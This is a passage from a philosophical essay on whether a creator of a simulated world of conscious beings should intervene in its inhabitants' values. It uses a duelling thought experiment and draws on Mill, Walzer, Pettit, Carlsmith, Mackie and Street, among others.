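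Suppose a government simulates a country of five million conscious people to find out how the real country would cope with a famine. It can starve them by letting the famine continue, ruin the forecast by sending food, or kill them all by ending the simulation. The government could claim that Satta's principle does not apply, because sending food would mean sacrificing the simulation's whole purpose. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument protects the inhabitants better, since losing a forecast is no better an excuse than losing a boat. The government's real mistake was starting the simulation without being prepared to feed its inhabitants and keep it running.

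A creator that finds duelling intolerable cannot solve the problem by switching off the duelling world. The 900 have very good lives, and in the milder version even the 100 have lives worth living. In the harsher version, ending the world would stop the torment of the 100, but it would also kill everyone, even though the creator could have stopped the attacks instead.

### A creator with aims of its own

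The arguments so far assume that a creator which intervenes is trying to help. The creator in Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008) believes this about himself. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, wants to evolve conscious minds inside an extremely fast computer before anyone else does. He tries to hire an AI researcher, Julie Dehghani, and tells her that part of her job would be to minimise the suffering. She asks what right they have to inflict any. Daniel replies that she must be grateful to exist, despite everything her ancestors went through. She agrees, but points out that nobody deliberately inflicted that suffering, and that humans could not have come into existence any other way.

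Daniel also plans to select for creatures that are happy to be alive and grateful to their creator. This is close to what Schwitzgebel and Garza warn against in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* when they discuss beings designed to sacrifice themselves cheerfully. Julie turns him down, so he hires somebody else.

Their project produces crab-like creatures called Phites. When two groups of Phites develop a useful skill, Daniel keeps those few thousand and has ten million others erased in an instant. He feels no guilt, because he thinks his extinctions must be the most painless in history. Later, to get the Phites to develop language, he and his colleague blight their main food crops and offer new food that they can get only by becoming cleverer. Several local species die out. Daniel keeps enough information to resurrect them, and regards himself as a just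 creator who happens not to be omnipotent.

Some of this would count in his favour under Satta's principle. He cares about suffering to some extent, and saving the surplus Phites would require new processors that cost about half a billion dollars each. But the cost arises only because his plan requires him to breed many more Phites than he can keep. He is like someone who adopts 40 dogs and then says he cannot afford to feed them. A high cost should excuse a creator less when its own project made the cost predictable.

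Daniel also doubts that the Phites are any more conscious than ordinary crabs. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note that British law now protects ordinary crabs.

Daniel's interventions look least like care during the famines. He could say that language will be good for the Phites, and it may be good for their descendants, but the Phites that starve will never speak. Language is also what Daniel needs from them. A reviewer in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) reports cheering when the created beings eventually find a way to decide their own future.

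A creator can also mix its aims with its care in less obvious ways. Chopra (2015), in *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences*, observes that parents are more tempted to intervene extensively when a child leaves the path they wanted. The creator of the duelling world disapproved of killing before it thought about the 100, so it has reason to distrust its concern for them. It could ask whether it would be satisfied with a measure that protected them completely and left the other 900 duelling. If not, it is probably not acting only for the sake of the 100.

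### Whose account of welfare

The main difficulty with this view is that a creator with a duty to promote welfare must still choose whose account of welfare to use. Even a creator with no aims of its own would face this choice. In some worlds the choice hardly matters. Dainton discusses Banks's earlier novel *Surface Detail*, in which billions of conscious people suffer intense pain in virtual hells for vast stretches of subjective time. Almost any account of welfare implies that whoever runs those hells should stop.

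In the duelling world, creators with different values could sincerely appeal to the same duty to promote the inhabitants' welfare and adopt opposite policies. One that valued safety would disarm everybody. One that valued courage might think that the 100 were languishing because they had never faced their fear, and make it impossible to refuse a challenge. A third might ask the 100 what they wanted. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention meaningful work, fulfilling relationships and creative achievement as goods that a maker should make more likely, but a duellist could say that duelling provides all three.

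Satta does not offer a theory of welfare, but two of his remarks favour a creator that consults the inhabitants. He says the Game Master owes the players circumstances that they themselves "would consider positive on balance". He also thinks people can release someone from a duty to help them if they understand what they are declining. He makes this point in response to an objection about a ruler who rescues an unconscious, shipwrecked stranger and brings him to an unfamiliar country. Satta thinks that if the stranger knows his situation and wants no more help, the ruler owes him none.

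The 900 could decline the creator's protection in the same way. Satta leaves open whether creatures could ever understand enough to release God, but the duellists know more than their creator about what it is like to die and return the next morning. However, they can decline protection only for themselves, not for the 100.

For the 100, the creator can sometimes act without settling what welfare is. When someone refuses a duel and a neighbour stabs her anyway, the stabbing is bad for her in her own view, in the creator's view, and on all three main theories of well-being. The creator that valued courage might disagree, but it would have to claim that being stabbed against her will benefits a woman who gains nothing from it that she wants or enjoys. The duty to protect therefore applies most clearly here, and it requires a creator that could easily stop such attacks to do so.

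The creator's duty is much less clear for the 100's other troubles. Suppose 60 of them only want to be safe from attack, 30 want all duelling to end, and ten wish they were braver. The creator could protect all 100 from attack, and the 900 would lose only the ability to attack people who have refused to duel. But the duellists would still despise those who refuse, and to end the contempt, the creator would have to change 900 minds. The 30 would also remain unsatisfied, because they hate living among people who kill each other for sport. On Schwitzgebel and Garza's view, the creator must spare them needless suffering, but whether their distress is needless depends on how much duelling is worth, and the 30 and the 900 disagree about that.

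## The view that the inhabitants should be left to settle their own values

On one view, the creator should let the 30 and the 900 argue about duelling for as long as their world runs. The inhabitants should decide how they live, even if the creator finds duelling barbaric and is right.

Philosophers have mostly defended this kind of restraint for governments facing their own citizens and for strong countries facing weaker ones. A foreign government usually knows little about the country it wants to improve, and its soldiers may die there. A creator, however, may know what every inhabitant thinks, and nobody can resist it. An argument that relies on the outsider's ignorance or the insiders' ability to fight back could therefore fail against a creator even if it works against a foreign government.

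### What people know about their own lives, and why choosing matters

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that nobody may use force against a competent adult except to prevent harm to others. Others may argue or plead with him for his own good, but never compel him. This freedom covers what people do together if everyone takes part with "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". It would protect two friends who agree to fight a duel, but not a challenger who stabs someone after she has refused to fight.

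One reason, which Mill gives in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, is that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on generalisations, which may be false or may not apply to the person in question. When the public interferes in someone's private life, it will therefore probably do so wrongly, and in the wrong place.

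This reason weakens as the creator comes to understand the inhabitants better. If a creator that has never died and come back somehow came to understand the duellists better than they understood themselves, this part of the case for leaving them to settle their own values would no longer hold.

Choosing for oneself has value even when someone else knows what is good. Mill allows that a man might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without choosing it, but asks what he would then be worth as a human being. He thinks that judgement and moral preference, like muscles, develop only through use, and that people use them only when they choose. Even if machines in human form could build our houses, fight our battles and say our prayers, he thinks it would be a loss to exchange people for them. He compares human nature to a tree that has to grow, rather than a machine built after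 a model. Mill meant the machine as a figure of speech, but the creator of a simulated population might actually be able to build its inhabitants after a model.

He adds that anyone who believes a good being made us should expect that being to enjoy seeing our abilities develop. A creator that followed this model would want the duellists to use their judgement about duelling, including whether to stop.

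However, choosing can have value without every option being valuable. Nobody in our world can choose to fight a duel and recover overnight, and lacking that option does not seem to have weakened our judgement. The argument is therefore strongest against a creator that keeps intervening, or that decides the moral questions its inhabitants care about most. Disabling the swords is a single change, but it does decide such a question for them.

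Mill also argues in *On Liberty* that society has the whole of childhood in which to make people reasonable, so if they grow up foolish, it has itself to blame and should not demand the power to command them as adults too. This argument applies even better to creators than to governments, because a creator has had more influence, having chosen the conditions in which every generation grew up. Someone who thinks that creators must intervene could reply that whoever caused a problem has more reason to fix it. That seems right about the attacks on the 100, but it is less convincing about the duels between friends, because the friends do not think there is a problem.

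### Freedom that somebody else provides

In the same year, Mill asked in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* whether a free country may help another people overthrow its rulers, and answered "as a general rule, No". He argued that people become attached to what they have fought for, and that the struggle teaches them the habits a free government needs. If foreigners hand them their liberty, it will have "nothing real, nothing permanent", and some general or clique will soon take it away.

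The point about permanence need not apply to a creator, which never has to leave and can make a reform a law of nature, as in Bartle's example of incorruptible elections. But this is also a reason for caution. People can usually get rid of a bad institution imposed by a foreign power once the foreigners leave, whereas if the creator is wrong about duelling, the mistake will last until the creator notices it.

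Mill makes some exceptions. Neighbouring countries may demand a compromise in a long civil war that neither side can win. Outsiders may also help a people fighting a foreign ruler, or a native tyrant kept in power by foreign arms. In the second case, the helper is only restoring the balance of forces inside the country, which foreigners have already disturbed.

Mill's exception for foreign arms is a problem for a creator that doesn't want to intervene, because the creator's rules affect every struggle in a simulated world. A persecuted minority in our world might at least hope to defeat its persecutors, but in the duelling world the persecutors return by the next morning. The 100 could win every fight on Monday and still face nine opponents each on Tuesday. Mill thought the real test of whether people were ready for freedom was whether enough of them would face labour and danger to win it.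 The 100 could face any amount of danger and never win, because of a rule the creator chose. By Mill's reasoning, the creator may therefore restore the balance it disturbed.

### The presumption that a community governs itself

The political philosopher Michael Walzer developed Mill's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). *The Moral Standing of States* (Walzer 1980) defends it against four critics who thought it protected tyrants. Walzer argues that foreigners must presume a "fit" between a community and its government, even an undemocratic one. The citizens of a tyranny have a right to rebel, but they may also decide not to, out of caution, loyalty or habit. An invading army takes that decision away from them, even if it means to free them. Foreigners may argue that the government is illegitimate but may not go to war over it.

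Walzer's argument relies partly on the ignorance of foreigners, who lack direct experience of a country's loyalties and resentments and can rarely tell which side most people support during a civil war. A creator, however, could count the inhabitants who secretly disliked duelling.

He also imagines an intervention without bloodshed. In an imaginary Algeria, a revolution has produced a repressive religious dictatorship that returns women to the authority of men. The regime is brutal but has deep roots in the country's history. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if added to Algeria's water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. It would erase their old political and religious culture and leave them with no sense of loss. Walzer much prefers Swedish social democracy and assumes his readers do too, but he is certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical.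 He argues that the Algerians' religion and politics are values for the Algerians, and that the Swedes' opinion of them cannot override that.

The chemical resembles a creator's power to edit minds, so the example suggests that the objection to imposing values does not depend on the use of military force. The objection still depends a little on the outsiders' ignorance. When Walzer adds an Algerian feminist movement to the story, he says that foreigners cannot judge how strong it is, but a creator could.

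But even a creator with perfect information about what people think today would not know what they would agree to after arguing about it. In Nicaragua, the Sandinista rebels lost a campaign against the Somoza government in 1978 and won another in the summer of 1979. In between, they negotiated a much broader alliance, which required them to make fairly explicit commitments about the government they would set up. Walzer argues that a foreign rescue in 1978 would have cut this bargaining short. Similarly, the opponents of duelling might spend a generation winning people over and finally settle for a rule nobody has thought of yet. A creator that disarmed everyone tonight would prevent that, even if it had accurate figures on current opinion. It could try to predict the result by running a copy of the world, but that would raise Banks's Simming Problem.

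Walzer allows outsiders to intervene in three situations: when a nation within a larger state is fighting for independence, when another foreign power has already joined a civil war, and when a government is massacring or enslaving its people. He later added the expulsion of very large numbers of people to the third situation. He excludes "ordinary" oppression because most states in history have been oppressive by democratic standards.

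### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to the power to interfere at will in another's choices, which a creator has even before it does anything. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent with this power over another dominates it, however rarely the power is used. Mounk and Pettit, in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, discuss a Roman example of a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does what he likes, but only because the master lets him, so the Romans did not consider him free. American colonists had a similar complaint in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed an unpopular tax but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

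Pettit counts it as interference to remove an option, replace it with a worse one, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these, and a creator has the power to do them all.

The argument from domination is stronger when applied to a creator. A slave might run away or poison the master, but the inhabitants can do neither. A creator who stays hidden still dominates them, because people can be dominated without knowing it. An inhabitant who finds out later will realise that she was in a bad position all along. But the dominating agent must know about its power, so Gualeni's creators who forgot that the simulation was running would not be dominating anyone.

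Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, or being another person's inferior. Subordination exists only between individuals, and only if they are in some way aware of it. On this view, neither a hidden creator nor a company would subordinate anyone. Kolodny also objects that Pettit's theory would find domination everywhere, since a large enough group could always gang up on you. Pettit replies that such a group only might come to exist, whereas a master already does. This reply doesn't exempt a creator from the charge of domination, because the creator already exists and could change the simulated world today.

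The argument is strong, but it does not quite support restraint. A creator that never touches the duelling world has the same power over it as one that meddles every week. If Pettit is right, a creator that leaves the inhabitants alone is still a master, though a kind one. To stop being a master, it would have to limit its power in a way it could not undo at will, which may not be possible.

### Being nice to those who want something else

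In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how we should treat agents whose values differ from ours. Clippy is a stock figure in discussions of AI risk, a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and would take people apart for their atoms. Carlsmith thinks that besides liking better things than paperclips, we are, or should be, nice, meaning that we respond directly to what others want. If some aliens do not want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them. Niceness also includes helping them "on their own terms" when we would give up little by doing so.

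Carlsmith imagines someone waking up in a civilisation of peaceful beings who do not suffer, are not especially happy and spend all their resources on paperclips. The newcomer could take over and put the resources to better use. Carlsmith much prefers joy and beauty to paperclips, but he thinks it very plausible that the newcomer should mostly leave these beings alone. He uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs.

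This argument applies to a creator better than most do, because it is meant for someone powerful enough to act without consequences. It demands even more of a creator that knows exactly what the duellists want, since that creator cannot claim to be uncertain. Only the practical reason for tolerance no longer applies. Carlsmith notes that tolerance helps agents with roughly equal power avoid damaging conflicts, but a creator has no conflict with the duellists to avoid.

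The creator might claim that nothing in the duelling world is properly the duellists' own, because the whole world runs on the creator's computer. Carlsmith answers part of this by saying that although your backyard is yours, you may not abuse children or digital minds there. He admits that it is often hard to say when something becomes someone's. Still, providing the duellists' world does not by itself give the creator a say in how they live, just as choosing the floorboards does not give a landlord a say in whether the tenants dance on them.

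Being nice means giving other people's wishes some weight, but not always deferring to them. Carlsmith rejects the view that we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because some people are sadists. He also thinks preventing abuse or genocide can justify crossing a boundary we should otherwise respect.

### The peoples Mill called barbarian

Mill excluded children from his principle, along with whole societies that he considered backward. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he wrote, provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, a passage from his essay on non-intervention, Mill gives two reasons. He argued that barbarians cannot be relied on to keep any rules, because their minds are "not capable of so great an effort", and that conquest is likely to benefit them, as he thought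 it had benefited Gaul and Spain. Mill had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

A creator could adopt this passage almost word for word, because the inhabitants know less than the creator, can do little for it in return, and would, in the creator's opinion, be better off under its direction. The gap between them is also much wider than any gap between two human societies. If a wide enough gap cancels the case for restraint, no creator ever has to show restraint.

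Mill's exclusion is a warning because he himself explained what was wrong with it. He observed that absolute princes, and others used to unlimited deference, usually feel completely confident of their opinions on nearly everything. He argued that we are entitled to act on a belief only if other people are free to contest it. The peoples he called barbarian had little chance to contest his low and false opinion of their minds. A creator hears even fewer objections, since the inhabitants may not know it exists. Requiring despotism to produce real improvement gives its subjects little protection if the despot decides what counts as improvement.

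One part of Mill's test is still useful. He says that liberty applies once people can improve themselves through free and equal discussion. This condition depends on what the inhabitants can do, not on how they compare with whoever wants to rule them. It would deny liberty to the dogs in the duelling world, but not to people who can spend years discussing a single fight.

### The 100 and the majority

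The case for restraint has so far treated the inhabitants as if they shared one set of values. In practice, if the creator leaves them to settle the matter, the 900 will settle it, because they would win any vote and, as we have seen, any war. Mill warned that what people call self-government is really the government of each person "by all the rest", and that a majority may want to oppress a minority.

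The danger is greatest for Walzer's argument, because the community whose values he protects from the Swedish chemical includes the women who live under the dictatorship. He accepts that it may seem paradoxical for people to have a right to a state that violates their rights. He replies that rights mean little without a political community to recognise and enforce them, and that outsiders who break into a community destroy it.

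That is a good reply to someone with an army, but a weaker one to a creator that could make swords fail only when someone aims them at a person who has refused to fight. Suppose a neighbour attacks each of the 100 about once a year. Walzer would probably call this ordinary oppression and tell outsiders to keep out. But a high threshold for intervention makes sense for armies because they kill people and bring down governments, and the creator's measure would do neither. The example of the chemical does not count against the measure either, because the chemical replaces everyone's beliefs, whereas a sword that fails leaves the attacker free to go on believing that cowards deserve to be attacked.

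Mill's discussion of the Mormons in *On Liberty* supports the 100 more strongly. He says their polygamy violates the principle of liberty, because it binds women and frees men from obligations to them. But he opposes sending an expedition to stop it, and is "not aware that any community has a right to force another to be civilised." He thinks outsiders should stay out only if the Mormons do not attack other peoples and let anyone who is dissatisfied leave, and only as long as those who suffer do not ask for help.

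The duelling world fails the condition about leaving, because its inhabitants cannot leave the simulation on their own. It technically meets the condition about asking for help, because the 100 have not asked. But if they do not know that anyone outside exists, they cannot ask, so their silence is not evidence that they are satisfied. Mill's reasons for leaving the Mormons alone therefore do not justify leaving the 100 to their attackers.

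Pettit's theory also supports protecting the 100 who refuse to duel. Pettit describes someone who walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer if each knows he could tell the newcomer to get out and the others would back him up. Likewise, the duellists dominate the 100 if each can count on the others' support when he attacks someone who has refused. Pettit considers people well enough protected if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, a test the 100 would fail under those conditions. So the creator's power over the inhabitants is objectionable, but it may also be the only thing that could free some of them from the others. *A Few Words on Mill Walzer and Nonintervention* (2009) finds a similar tension in liberal thought, where the principles of human dignity that support non-intervention have also been used to justify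 overriding it.

A duellist could object that even this protection imposes a value. His tradition may hold that refusing a challenge is a grave insult, and that the person insulted must respond by attacking whoever refused. By protecting people who refuse, the creator would be siding with consent against that tradition. Carlsmith concedes that his kind of tolerance takes a stand and is not fully neutral. A creator that wants to respect its inhabitants therefore has to decide whether to respect each of them or the population as a whole. The arguments about choosing one's own life all support respecting each of them, which requires stopping attacks on people who refuse to duel.

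The same reading gives little support to the 30 who want all duelling to end. Mill denies that there is any "parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone who is offended that he holds it. By that standard, their distress at other people's voluntary duels gives them no claim to prevent them. This seems harsh because the distress is real, but if being offended gave people a right to interfere, the 900 who are offended when people refuse to fight would have it too, and there are 30 times as many of them.

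Contempt is a harder case. Mill thinks we may avoid people we look down on, as long as we don't make a show of avoiding them, and may warn others about them. He also thinks public opinion can be more oppressive than law, because it leaves fewer means of escape. One duellist who will not dine with a coward is choosing his own company. If all 900 do the same, and they include the baker and the only doctor, refusing a duel may make life so hard that some of the 100 will accept. The creator would then see duels to which both people had agreed.

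## How far moral disagreement among people is a guide

Mill, Walzer and Pettit were mostly thinking about how people should treat other people. To use their arguments against a creator, we need an analogy: people disagree about what is good, and we do not usually let one side remake the other to suit itself, so a creator should not remake its inhabitants either.

The analogy combines two claims. The first is that people disagree so much about the good that there is probably no single truth about it for a creator to know. The second is that, whoever is right, neither side may simply make the other live by its values.

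Even if no moral claim is true independently of what anyone thinks, it does not follow that imposing your values on others is wrong. The claim that it is wrong would not be independently true either, so a creator that enjoys imposing its values need not have made a mistake. People who believe in moral truths can also object to imposing them. Estlund, for example, believes in them but denies that knowing them gives anyone authority over others.

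### Mackie's argument from relativity

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that there are no objective values, partly because of moral disagreement. Richard Joyce sets out the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*. Moral views vary enormously and moral disputes are unusually hard to settle, and Mackie asks what best explains this. For example, some cultures practise monogamy and approve of it, while others do neither. Mackie's explanation was that monogamy developed in some places and not in others, and that people came to approve of whatever arrangement they had. He thought this much more likely than the alternative, that one culture can see moral facts about marriage that the others cannot.

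Mackie did not think that disagreement always counts against objectivity. Scientists usually disagree because they lack evidence, but he doubted that a lack of evidence explains disputes about marriage. According to a passage quoted in Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity*, if moral codes are perceptions of objective values, most of those perceptions must be "seriously inadequate and badly distorted".

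Mackie's explanation fits the duelling world well. The creator decided that death would last one night, a duelling culture developed, and 900 people now approve of the way of life they were born into. But the explanation fits the creator equally well, since the creator approves of a rule against killing that it learned in a world where death is permanent.

According to Joyce, realists have two main replies: they can deny that moral disagreement is as deep as it looks, or accept that it is deep and deny that Mackie has the best explanation. Those who deny its depth usually attribute the disagreement to different factual beliefs or different circumstances. Two villages might disagree about feeding strangers in winter because in one, a generous family would starve by March. The creator and the duellists may likewise share a principle against causing serious loss but apply it to deaths of very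 different lengths.

*Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), from the Swedish university MDU, reports some evidence that, at least for manners, judgements of what is appropriate vary more between situations than between cultures. People all over the world think it inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but fine while walking down the street.

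Mackie replied that people often make moral judgements without applying a general principle. Something about an act immediately strikes them as wrong, and the same act strikes other people quite differently. The creator's horror at seeing a sword go through somebody's chest is probably like this. The creator might well still feel it even with proof that the victim would lose only an afternoon and an evening.

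*The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, uses "convergentists" for realists who grant that a certain kind of disagreement would be a problem for them but deny that anyone has yet observed it. Suppose the creator and the duellists agreed on every fact about duelling, including what it is like to die and come back, and still disagreed about whether to allow it. Convergentists would then have to attribute the disagreement to something else, such as bias or poor reasoning, or admit that it was the kind that would be a problem for them.

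Realists could also concede some cases because, as Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, they claim only that *some* moral truths are objective. They could agree with Mackie about monogamy, and perhaps about duels between friends, and still think it objectively wrong to stab someone who has refused to fight.

Mackie's argument gives the creator good reason to doubt convictions that closely match its upbringing. It is weaker as a proof that there are no moral truths. If persistent disagreement showed that a question had no true answer, then the question of whether values are objective would have none either, since philosophers have disagreed about it for centuries.

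### Moral Twin Earth

A creator might try to avoid the dispute by claiming that the duellists mean something different by "good". If so, they would not be contradicting the creator, just as an English football fan who says that footballs are round does not contradict an American fan who says that they are not.

Some realists hold a theory of meaning that seems to support this. They think that moral properties are natural, and that a moral word refers to whichever property governs how people use it. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives an example: if an act's tendency to maximise happiness governs our praise and blame, then "right" refers to that tendency.

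In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against this theory by imagining a planet much like ours, whose people also use "right" to praise each other and decide what to do. But a different property governs their use of the word, such as conformity to certain duties, whether or not that makes anyone happier. A visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise when this would make people happier overall, and a local says it is not. According to the theory, both are speaking truly, because they are talking about different properties. Yet they seem to disagree, and they would probably object if told that they did not.

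*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* locates the problem in the theory of reference. Causes plausibly fix what a person's name or a word like "water" refers to, but it is less plausible that they do so for moral words. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that our intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Enoch's realism escapes the objection because he does not think moral truths are natural facts.

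A creator could build something close to Moral Twin Earth. People in the creator's world might use "good" mostly for whatever spares people pain, while people in the duelling world use it mostly for whatever takes courage. If Horgan and Timmons are right, the creator could not dismiss the duellists as talking about something else, because both sides use the word to decide what to do, and they want incompatible things done with the same swords.

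Moral disagreement does not show that one side is mistaken. Two sisters who inherit a field may disagree about whether to plant apples or keep horses, even if neither believes anything false about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that philosophers have used disagreement both to support moral realism and to attack it. The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment helps explain how both are possible. People argue as if they were discussing the same subject, but they might argue the same way merely because they have to share a world.

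### What 60 societies praise

Mackie treated the great variety of moral codes as a familiar fact. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for values that every society shares. According to their theory, called morality-as-cooperation, moral rules are solutions to the recurring problems of living together. They used game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another, to identify seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere should consider good:

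- helping family
- helping one's group
- returning favours, and also injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting other people's property

To test this, they searched an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' detailed descriptions of particular societies, using a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. They found 3,460 paragraphs that might concern morality. Coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. In 961 of the 962 cases they recorded, the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people for stealing openly because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. The researchers conclude that Locke was wrong to claim that almost every moral principle is condemned by some society.

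The 961 observations are weaker evidence than they seem. The instructions allowed coders to count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, which made positive results easier to get. Two of the three coders also co-wrote the paper. And the records often did not mention a value. The coders found approval of respecting property in 90% of the societies, but approval of bravery in only 53% and of dividing disputed resources in only 15%. The researchers reasonably attribute much of this to thin records, since they tended to find more of the values where they had more paragraphs to read. Still, they looked for societies that condemned any of the seven values and found none.

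Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words such as "gallant", "birthright" and "ownership". They again found most of the seven values in most societies, with only small differences between regions. But in a test on 2,436 paragraphs that people had already coded, the program found 110 of the 138 that expressed approval of helping family and wrongly flagged another 469. It also did not distinguish praise from blame, so a text that condemned helping one's family would get the same score as one that recommended it. The larger study is therefore decent evidence that these subjects come up all over the world, but adds little to show that people agree about them.

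The list may also make people seem to agree more than they do. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust and moral purity. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Decoding morality across cultures*, describes a survey of 19 nations in which purity was the moral concern that varied most. If people disagree most about purity, a list that omits it will tend to overstate how much they agree.

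In a comment published with the 2019 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar complaint about sex and the treatment of the dead. He also thought that hitting someone might be closer to the core of morality than any of the seven. Curry and colleagues replied that whether harm is wrong depends on the context, since unprovoked battery is bad, self-defence is good, and harm in some kinds of contest is morally neutral. The duellists could use this reply to argue that a duel is a contest and that only the attacks on people who refuse are battery.

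Even complete agreement about the seven values would not settle the dispute over duelling, because bravery is one of them. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer who described physical bravery as the chief virtue of the Mapuche of South America. Another they quote reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, have no duels in which a man can prove himself, and treat healers as heroes. These two human societies differ about courage roughly as much as the duellists and their creator do.

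Curry and colleagues did not measure how societies rank the seven values, but they had the impression that the rankings differ. Some societies seemed to put family above the group, and others the reverse. In some, the duty to take revenge was overwhelming, while in others the desire for group harmony was stronger. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, doubts that there is a uniquely correct way to resolve every serious conflict between values. The creator and the 900 may both care about courage and peace between neighbours, and disagree only about which should give way. If Wong is right, there may be no correct answer for the creator to impose, even though they share the same values.

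### Inhabitants with different problems

If morality solves problems of cooperation, people agree about it because they have similar problems. They live in groups, have relatives, and want things that others also want. Curry and colleagues predict agreement only where these problems arise, so beings that do not have them might have quite different values. Inhabitants who appeared fully grown, with no relatives, would have little use for family values. If they could freely copy any object, they might struggle to see what was so bad about theft.

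Most of the seven values should still make sense to the duellists, who have families and neighbours and presumably can't all own the best sword. The main difference is that their wounds heal overnight. In our world, animals and people often settle conflicts by displaying their strength, because a real fight could cripple both sides. For the duellists, a real fight does little more lasting harm than a display. The theory therefore gives us reason to expect them to fight more than we do and perhaps to rank bravery higher, even if they reason about their circumstances as well as we reason about ours.

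The theory is even less help with the creator's own conduct. The creator has no problems of cooperation to solve with the simulation's inhabitants, so the theory, like the Hobbesian account of duty, gives the powerful no reason to care about the weak.

Agreement among people is therefore useful evidence about inhabitants who share our problems, but much weaker evidence about those who do not. It also does not show that the shared values are true. Curry and colleagues explain agreement by people's common problems, just as Mackie explained disagreement by their different ways of life, and neither explanation requires moral facts.

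### Where the creator's own values come from

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that the origins of our values are a serious problem for moral realism. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, people who cared about their children generally left more descendants than those who didn't, so most of us care about our children. Realists have to explain how this process relates to the independent moral truths they believe in, and Street thinks they have no good explanation.

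If there is no relation between selection and moral truth, selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. A realist could instead say that grasping moral truths gave our ancestors a selective advantage. Street replies that this is poor science because there is a simpler explanation. Selection favoured caring for children because it helps them survive, whether or not there is an independent truth that we should care for them. Antirealists avoid the dilemma because they hold that what is valuable depends on our attitudes, so it is no coincidence that the two match.

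Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the view that our moral attitudes track moral facts is less implausible than most philosophers assume, and that the three main objections to it fail. A Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes the common objection that Street's reasoning would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. It would be strange if our reasons for beliefs about the age of the earth depended on our attitudes.

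Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma gives realists no new problem, whether or not pleasure is usually good. If it is, realists can explain how evolution led us to a true belief, since it made us enjoy things and think well of enjoying them. If it isn't, evolution misled us, and realists should accept that. This may reassure someone who is already confident that pleasure is usually good, but it would not help the creator and the duellists settle their dispute, because each side could start from the claim it favours and give a favourable account of how it came to believe it.

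The creator can trace the causes of the duellists' values in much more detail than biologists can trace ours. It could show them the line of code that makes death last one night and tell them that this is the only reason they enjoy killing each other. That would not prove them wrong, just as pupils who believe that seven eights are 56 are still right even if their teacher knows exactly why they believe it.

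The duellists could also make the same argument against the creator's values. A human creator's hatred of killing has an evolutionary history too, since being relaxed about murder was usually dangerous for its ancestors. If the creator lives in a simulation itself, another designer may have chosen its values. The creator's values are no more reliable just because it has better records of the duellists' history than of its own.

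Unlike natural selection, a creator can aim for accuracy when it designs its inhabitants' moral beliefs, for example by giving them Bartle's sense for right and wrong. Such inhabitants might have a better answer to Street than we do, since somebody would have built their moral sense to be accurate. But it would be accurate only if the creator's own moral beliefs were right, and those beliefs have causes too.

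### Treating those who differ

The claim about treatment starts from the observation that people in a moral disagreement do not usually let one side remake the other. Duelling is an important exception. European states outlawed it while many gentlemen still believed that their honour required it, and few people now think the law wronged them. But deaths from duelling were permanent, the lawmakers had to obey the law themselves, and a later government could have repealed it. None of this is true when a creator disables the swords of simulated duellists.

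Whether the usual rule of restraint applies to a creator depends on why people follow it. One practical reason, which Carlsmith mentions, is that tolerance saves people of roughly equal power from damaging conflicts. A creator need not fear such conflicts. Curry and colleagues note that one solution to a bargaining problem is to divide things in proportion to each side's power, which gives equal shares only when the sides are equally powerful. If people had no other reason for tolerance, the rule would not apply to a creator.

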